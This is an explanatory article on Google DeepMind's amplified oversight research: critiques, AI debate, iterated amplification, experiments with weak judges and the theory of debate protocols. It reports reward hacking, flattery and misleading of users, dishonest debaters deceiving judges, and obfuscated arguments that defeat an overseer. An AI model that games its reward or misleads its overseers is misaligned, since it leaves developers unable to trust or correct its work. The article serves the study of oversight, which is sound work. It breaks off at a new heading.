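# Amplified oversight: Google DeepMind's approach to supervising AI beyond human ability

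## The problem, the early proposals and the name, 2018 to 2024

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's name for ways of reliably evaluating AI work that people cannot judge unaided. Most use AI systems to find mistakes in other AI systems' work and explain them to a person, who then decides. The main ideas date from 2018, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three related proposals between May and November. Google DeepMind's safety researchers were using the name by August 2024, though the approach is usually called scalable oversight elsewhere.

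### Where human ratings stop working

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes several answers to the same request and human raters mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the first model over many rounds of trial and error so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. People could instead write good answers for the model to imitate, but rating is quicker and cheaper, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI.

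RLHF depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score, so if the raters or the reward model make regular mistakes, the model learns to exploit them. The reward then rises while the work gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a clear case from Atari video games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward rose during training while its actual game score collapsed.

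The researchers could see the gap because Atari games have a built-in score. The symptoms are subtler in tasks without one, such as writing a legal opinion or a research plan. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn undeserved reward. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), saves labour but doesn't solve the problem, because the model then learns to exploit the judge's errors.

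Better models are harder to rate because their best work may look strange. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the now-famous Move 37. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, put the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000 and note that even Go experts did not see at first how good it was. A rater who scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked it down. Leike and colleagues had used the same move in 2018 to argue that supervisors have to tell surprising solutions, which training should reward, from surprising tricks, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator, which it should penalise.

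A game of Go ends with a winner, but for some other work the result arrives too late to be of much use in training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of economic policy, which people might judge by watching growth for several years.

The 2025 plan gives an example closer to office work, in which an AI drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that the text does what the client wanted, so a single rating would cost too much. But a second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few bad lines, and a lawyer could judge those lines quickly. Recognising a flaw once someone has pointed it out is much easier than finding it. The remedies researchers have proposed all rely on some difference of this kind.

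### Critiques

The smallest change to RLHF is to give the human rater a critic, a second model that lists the mistakes in the first model's work. The rater reads both the work and the list before giving a score. The rater no longer has to search the contract for mistakes, but still has to decide whether each objection is correct and how much it matters.

Shah and colleagues describe two projects that built such critics. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues collected human-written critiques of texts such as summaries, and trained a language model to write similar ones. The critiques consistently helped both people and other models notice problems. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained critics to catch bugs in AI-written code, and raters with a critic caught more bugs than raters working alone.

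According to the review of earlier work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the critic, CriticGPT, beat individual people. It also helped the people who worked with it, but together they did not beat CriticGPT by itself.

Misplaced trust can produce this pattern. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described an AI assistant that searched for evidence on factual claims and wrote a report for human raters. Raters who trust such an assistant too much do worse than they would alone whenever it is wrong, while those who trust it too little ignore good advice. Bridgers had no results to share at the time. The difficulty is general, because a critique is also AI work and the rater may be unable to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one.

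### Debate

Debate adds a second AI that can answer the critic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, then all at OpenAI, set out the basic game:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
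4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each earns reward by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose, in the contract example, that the client wanted the right to leave if the supplier delivers more than 30 days late. One debater, Alice, drafted the contract and says it grants this right. The other, Bob, disagrees and quotes a clause that forbids the client to leave without the supplier's written consent. Alice quotes the next paragraph, which lifts that restriction when the supplier misses a delivery. Bob then quotes a definition from the opening pages, under which a delivery counts as missed only after 180 days. Alice has no reply. The judge has read three short passages out of several thousand pages and only has to decide whether 180 days defeats the client's purpose, which it does, so Bob wins.

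A judge who stopped after Bob's first quotation would have reached the right verdict for a bad reason, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would have reached the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one side sees no way of changing the judge's mind. They also want a debater who abandons an argument for a new one to lose. If Bob had dropped the consent clause and started complaining about payment terms, the judge should have ruled for Alice. This rule is harsh by the standards of human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk, but it keeps the debate to a single line of argument, short enough for a person to follow. The quotations also have to be genuine, because if Bob could invent a definition, the judge would have no reliable basis for a decision.

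Irving and colleagues compare the game to Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can watch the champion finish the game against another champion and count the score. That one game is evidence of whether the move was good, although a full explanation would have to cover an enormous tree of possible games.

Developers would use debate mainly in training. The reward trains the model to give answers that withstand an opponent's criticism, so afterward it can answer without an opponent. Human judges would not have to read every training debate, because a reward model could learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

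All of this rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported it with an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, but said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim also assumes a competent judge. Debate reduces the human's task to judging the last disputed point, and if the judge cannot assess that point, the more persuasive debater may win.

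### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, the human breaks up the question instead of judging an argument about it. The human, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and writes a smaller question that would help. A copy of the AI model, X, answers it. H asks several more, then uses the replies to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team of one human and several copies of the model. They then train X to give the team's answers on its own. The improved X becomes the helper in the next round, so the team can tackle harder questions, and X again learns to match the team. To spare H's time, another model learns to imitate H's choices and produces the training examples.

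At the start X answers at random, so the team can solve only what H could solve alone. X learns those easy answers first and builds on them. To review the contract, H might begin by asking for the client's largest risks, divide that question by chapter and then by clause, and stop when each question concerns a few lines. No human reads the whole text. H has to decide which smaller questions to ask and what the replies mean together. H can get the second part wrong without any helper noticing. For example, an H who treats each chapter separately will miss a flaw that arises only from the combination of two distant clauses.

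Christiano and colleagues tested the training procedure on five toy computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiment showed that the training loop can be stable. But a hand-written program divided the problems instead of a person, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the experiment gave no evidence on whether people can divide up realistic work.

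Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind, stays closer to RLHF. Developers first train an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough for people to rate. A₁ then helps people rate a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, A₂ helps them rate A₃, and so on. One example in the paper is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The human scores the novel using these reports. Each helper's task is easier than writing the novel, and most educated people could check the helpers' work.

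The scheme depends on evaluating a result being easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues think this is true of many tasks. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it unless the agent also has to explain its answer. The human still has to list every aspect of the work that needs checking. If no helper examines whether the plot makes sense, the agent writing the novel can get a perfect score with an incoherent plot. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could act as its critic, looking for omissions. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the agents trained with its help. This matters more as the chain lengthens, because the human does a smaller share of the checking at each step.

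### The name

Debate began at OpenAI, but by July 2022 Geoffrey Irving was leading the scalable alignment team at DeepMind, as Filan (2022) mentions in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. The field already called the problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bridgers still used that term in the July 2024 talk.

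A month later, on 20 August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarised their team's recent work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* and used a different name, amplified oversight. They listed it as one of the team's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half, alongside frontier safety, which includes testing whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amplified oversight aims to supervise "any single situation" as closely as possible to the way a human would if they completely understood why the AI produced its output. This standard applies even when the AI surpasses people across a very broad range of abilities. If the contract-writing AI chose a clause because of an obscure court ruling, this ideal supervisor would know about the ruling too. The 2025 plan added that the ideal supervisor would also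 have unlimited ability to reflect on the decision.

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan explained that they avoided "scalable" because their aim "does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as in monitoring". A debate might give a sound verdict on one contract but cost far too much to run on every message a chatbot sends. A cheap automatic filter could check every message but fail on the difficult ones. Anthropic's definition also concerns the system's abilities, not the number of its outputs, so the disagreement is more about what the word suggests than about what the field is trying to do.

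Shah, Farquhar and Dragan warned that even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough to make a model safe, since a model that behaves well in the situations its training covered can still behave badly in new ones. They expected to need other methods, including monitoring, to address this.

The word "amplified" had been used in this context before. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a scheme in which a human with access to a model, called an "amplified" human in iterated amplification, oversees that same model during training. The older name, "scalable oversight", also remained in use. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, including Shah, that accompanied the 2025 paper, gave "Scalable Oversight" as another name for amplified oversight. In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues listed "scalable oversight" among the keywords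 of their paper on debate training, while Kenton's online announcement of the paper credited the work to Google DeepMind's "Amplified Oversight team".

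## Tests of whether debate helps a weak judge

From 2022 onward, researchers tested debate by asking people or AI models to argue and counting how often a judge picked the right answer. In the experiments below, researchers did not train the debaters on the verdicts, so the results show how well a debate informs a judge but are little evidence of what a model would learn from trying to win. Such a test needs questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge does not, so the early studies restricted the judge's access to a text.

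### Hiding the text

Most of these studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to back each argument with short extracts. The 194 crowdworkers who judged had only 90 seconds with the story. They did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments.

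The opposing arguments in that study did not respond to each other, which might have explained the failure. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from the judge, a design known as information asymmetry. The debaters could read the story and reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

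The same researchers introduced consultancy as a comparison. One expert argues for an answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. They choose the expert's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater cannot tell true from false and the model may be trying to mislead.

When people did the arguing, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04). Judges saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

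When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. It was also a weak debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

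Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear gain in judges' accuracy with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The table gives the judges' accuracy in the 2023 and 2024 studies.

| Year | Debaters or consultant | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
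|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | about 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | about 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between guessing and reading.

Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped them more when they defended right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Debate's supporters hope for this pattern, since training would push models to be as persuasive as possible. But Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that the AI judge was too easy to exploit in consultancy, where it sided with the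 consultant about 90% of the time. The contrast may therefore be partly due to that judge's weakness.

### Google DeepMind's study

It was also unclear how much the arguments had contributed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, noted that Khan and colleagues' AI judge did better with the verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Extra rounds of debate had not helped either. The 2022 crowdworkers had shown a similar pattern. Perhaps debate helped mainly by finding the right sentence to quote.

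The Google DeepMind team therefore ran nine tasks, six of which hid nothing from the judge. Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. Three tasks withheld a text, as before. Five covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, school mathematics and graduate-level science, and the ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, and they answered under six conditions:

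- **Direct answering:** the judge saw only the question and the two answers.
- **Direct answering with the text:** the judge also read the text, in the three tasks that had one.
- **Consultancy:** the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.
- **Open consultancy:** the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself.
- **Debate:** two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds.
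- **Open debate:** one debater argued for the answer it would have chosen, and the other had to oppose it.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. The researchers called this encouraging but thought consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argued for a wrong answer. Direct answering was a harder baseline, but on the hidden-text tasks debate beat it for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest.

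On the five text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. The researchers gave most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

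The open versions are closer to real training, where a model usually defends the answer it thinks is right. When allowed to choose which answer to defend, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct one on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. A judge that always agreed with it would therefore score 88% on the hidden-text tasks without catching any of its mistakes.

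Open consultancy came close to this failure, because the consultant convinced judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges in open debate did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, but much better when it was wrong. That may be a good tradeoff for training, since a judge that approves mistakes teaches the model to repeat them.

Average accuracy does not show this difference. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more reward a model receives for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. This measure compares the incentives directly, without assuming how often a consultant would choose to lie.

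### Three disappointments

In August 2024 Google DeepMind's safety team listed three ways in which the results had fallen short. Every judge did better reading a text than watching a debate about it with the text hidden, although in theory a good debate should let a judge do about as well or even better. The team also found that debate had no clear gain over direct answering when nothing was hidden.

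The third disappointment was that judge accuracy rose only slightly with the debaters' skill, mostly on the hidden-text tasks. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to an enhanced Gemini 1.5 Pro, argue against one another, and rated their persuasiveness by wins and losses, as chess players are rated. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer. But if debate is to supervise future models, judge accuracy has to keep rising as those models improve.

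Kenton and colleagues blamed the judges, because the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. They had read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, and the judge ignored it. The debaters were copies of the same model as the judge, so the model could raise an objection as a debater and miss its importance as a judge.

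The other 12 debates, about common misconceptions, fit the diagnosis less well. The outcomes of six depended on ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer. Only three of the errors came from the judge's faulty logic or inattention.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that training had prepared the models to answer questions directly, but that judging a debate was unfamiliar to them. If so, practice at judging might help. The safety team's next step was to train AI judges to judge more like humans, before training any debaters.

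### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested debate again in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using stronger models and hiding no information from the judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of it acted as the critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments, and labelled the solution right or wrong. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

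The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1. For the label "wrong", F1 combines the share of rejected solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "right", so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

The table shows how much debate added to the score and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

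| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

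The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, and the researchers consider that estimate more reliable. Using that estimate, the three successful pairs gained about 7 to 16 points, mainly because their judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It was not enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since all five debaters were, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

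*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' online account, gives an example of each outcome. In one, a program had to build a tree (a branching structure) of *n* points whose branch sizes added up to a given total *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic was added, it stated the correct minimum and gave a request that the program should have refused. The judge then worked through a case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

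In the other example, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero. The program contained no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later replies left the scores of the three successful pairs almost unchanged, and the verdicts with and without those replies agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. This is evidence for a single critique more than for a full debate. The result may not carry over to training, though. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object to bad solutions, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut. A critic rewarded for winning might invent more false objections.

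Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a general rule. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one is met. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

Later tests with nothing hidden from the judge have not settled whether debate helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge was 84.9% before it read the debates and 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

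Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the models should be opponents. They propose instead that two models with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may change its answer. Weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions this way, against 49.2% with standard debate. If the models come to agree, the judge no longer has to choose between arguments it cannot follow. But the method assumes that both models are generally honest, while debate is meant to work even when one is lying.

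### Hidden texts and weak judges as substitutes

No one can yet test debate on AI that surpasses people at everything, so researchers test it on smaller gaps in ability between judge and debaters. If debate can raise a non-expert's judgments to an expert's level, it might also help experts judge work beyond their own ability.

Hiding a text from the judge makes the gap between judge and debaters easy to control, but the judge lacks only information and can usually understand the right sentence once a debater quotes it. A superhuman AI might rely on a chain of reasoning that the judge cannot follow even when shown every step. Verified quotations also give the judge reliable evidence that is unavailable for many real questions.

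A weak AI judge really is less capable than the debaters, but its weaknesses may differ from a person's. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were better judges than AI models under every condition, so tests with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a person. The tests could also overestimate the benefit, because developers had trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers than a model that was trying to deceive.

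## The April 2025 safety plan and why it relies on debate

In Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, Shah and colleagues made debate the main focus of their future work on amplified oversight, despite the disappointing results of 2024. Language models had become good enough to test parts of debate in practice, and mathematicians could study its rules before superhuman AI existed. The mathematics was also the main reason Shah and colleagues preferred debate to other ways of supervising superhuman AI.

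### Where amplified oversight fits in the plan

The plan discusses amplified oversight under misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions. Shah and colleagues distinguish two causes. In specification gaming, the model learns to exploit a flawed reward signal. In goal misgeneralisation, the model pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training.

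Amplified oversight targets specification gaming. If a contract-writing AI hides awkward clauses because lawyers never notice them, better verdicts on its contracts remove the incentive to hide them. But if the AI drafts good contracts in training and then misbehaves when a client gives it control of a bank account, those verdicts won't help. Here the plan relies on training in a wider range of situations. Monitoring and limits on what the AI can access are a second line of defence.

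The plan's case for debate starts from a principle called informed oversight, which holds that developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and were right to endorse every output. Amplified oversight is less ambitious and applies this principle to one output at a time. People don't know a superhuman AI's reasons for an output, but a copy of the AI might, and debate rewards the copy for revealing them.

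Because these verdicts take a lot of resources to produce, developers can use a limited number of them to train a reward model, or to write instructions for a language model that acts as a less resource-intensive judge. Either substitute could still be open to reward hacking. After release, a lightweight monitor could check everything the AI does and pass the most suspicious cases to a more intensive process such as debate.

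### The alternative, and two limits

The plan's main alternative to debate is weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues studied in 2023. Developers using this method expect human feedback on hard tasks to contain mistakes. They train a strong model on that feedback anyway, but adjust the training so that the model learns what the supervisors intended.

Shah and colleagues object that nobody has a good theory of how to make the adjustment with any guarantee of success. The model might learn the supervisor's mistakes. They say they are currently more hopeful about improving the feedback itself, and they tie this view to their belief in debate's theoretical properties.

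Debate reduces a hard question to easier ones, but the people judging those may still be biased. They may favour longer answers, for instance, or answers that match their own beliefs. Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding questions on which the bias is extreme or modelling the bias and correcting for it.

In online comments, Irving, who has since left DeepMind, describes debate as a shortcut through an enormous computation made of human judgments. If people would reach the wrong conclusion even after working through the whole computation, a perfect debate would only lead them to that conclusion faster. One of Irving's concerns is that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

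An AI may also have reasons it cannot put into words, such as a pattern it learned from a huge set of examples and cannot describe briefly. Shah and colleagues think amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but they don't explain how. In an ordinary debate, an AI that is right for reasons it cannot express could lose to one that is wrong but has a good argument.

### What a limited judge can decide

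The theory concerns how hard a problem a limited judge can settle with the debaters' help. A limited judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, which is called polynomial growth.

If one adviser supplies a solution, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. One winning game doesn't prove this, because the opponent might have played differently.

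Debate can settle such a question because the judge follows only one line of play, as in the earlier comparison with Go. If a debate lasts 20 turns and each turn offers 10 possible replies, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads one. To play perfectly, the debaters have to choose each reply in light of everything that could follow. The proof can leave the judge so little work because it assumes the debaters are capable of this enormous amount of computation.

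The original rules also let a debater tell different lies in different debates. Suppose Alice's contract uses the word "delivery" throughout. Because each judge hears only one of her definitions, Alice could define it as arrival at the client's warehouse in a debate about late goods, and as dispatch from the factory in a debate about payment.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano devised a remedy called cross-examination, in which Bob can erase Alice's memory of the current debate and ask her what "delivery" means. Alice no longer knows which answer would help her, and she is penalized if her answer contradicts the one she gave in the debate. With this rule, perfect debaters can help a limited judge settle a larger class of problems, NEXP, which includes some whose solutions may be exponentially long.

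### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of cross-examination to calculate how little the judge needs to read. In its basic example, the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. The judge and the debaters all know the circuit's design.

1. Alice, who argues that the final output is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
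2. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's list ends in 1, Bob can name the final gate instead.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, its value and its two inputs, and checks only that gate.

Suppose the true output is 1 but Alice's list ends in 0. The first wrong value in her list must come from a gate whose inputs were right, so Bob can always find a gate that exposes the lie.

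Naming one gate among *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one more bit. Alice still has to write out over a million values, so the debate is long even though the judge reads very little of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to every problem that debates of polynomial length can settle. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is close to the minimum, because the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question.

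The bound is on the number of bits and doesn't include the effort of judging them. A lawyer, for example, may need an hour to decide what one disputed clause means. The result also depends on Bob finding the bad gate, which is easy in a circuit because he can recalculate every value. But many real arguments rest on claims that neither debater can check so easily.

### Obfuscated arguments

Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that experiments with people had exposed this weakness. At OpenAI, Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them. But the dishonest debater could still win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, when neither side knew where the mistake was.

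Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is true. Exactly one step is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere, and Alice replies that an opponent who knew of a mistake could show it. Bob can only guess, so in 99 cases out of 100 the judge examines a true step and Alice wins. If each step rests on another 100-step argument, and the false step's argument also contains a single mistake, Bob's chance of finding that mistake falls to 1 in 10,000.

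The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, since an honest argument of 100 steps may look the same. If Bob could win just by expressing doubt, Bob could defeat true conclusions too, and training would reward vague objections instead of obfuscated arguments.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution, doubly-efficient debate. The original proof assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Under the new rules, an honest debater with realistic computing power can win even against a liar with unlimited power. But the method covers a more limited class of problems, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Roughly, these are problems where the honest debater can work through all of the reasoning and so find any mistake in it.

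In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then has to choose an estimate that is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. In the 100-step argument, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

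The same arithmetic can hurt an honest Alice. Even if all 100 steps are true, Bob can assign each a probability of 99%, which is almost right, and make the correct conclusion look unlikely. The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. An argument can meet this condition if it rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but not if one false step defeats it.

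According to Irving, Alice also has to know how to answer the smaller claims correctly, and the two debaters have to be the same model or similar ones. A stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob can't answer.

### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues simplified Bob's task in October 2026. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in individual claims, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the claims, and the debate turns to that claim.

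In the main example, an AI has completed a social science project, and Alice defends its choice of a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 qualify. If Alice is wrong about the majority, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false one. Ten independent attempts would expose Alice more than 90% of the time.

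If Alice had said that only 50 papers qualified, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can win by pointing this out.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this dependence. When the overall claim is false, Bob can choose the smaller claims so that each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of reaching another false one. In the example with two-thirds support, ρ is about 4. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, which has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of being false.

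With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this chance is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate 200 times would take about 200 human judgments and would expose a false claim more than 95% of the time. If every claim divided into 99 smaller ones, checking all of them would take 99³ judgments, or about 970,000.

The new rules apply to the same problems as prover-estimator debate but give stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning reply could depend in a complicated way on Alice's strategy, and the guarantee held only on average across questions. Li and colleagues expect the change to make training more stable.

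This doesn't help Bob find the false step in the 100-step argument. Alice loses for using that argument because it has a sensitivity of 100. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step and fails if one judgment is wrong. But some important claims also fail if one part is wrong. A contract is safe only if none of its clauses defeats the client's purpose, and one bad line can break a program. Alice would need a less fragile argument for such a claim, and there may not be one.

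Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's answers without assuming anything about how they reach them. Better rules alone therefore won't remove the restriction, and extending debate to more problems will require assumptions about how people make judgments.

### Objections to the plan

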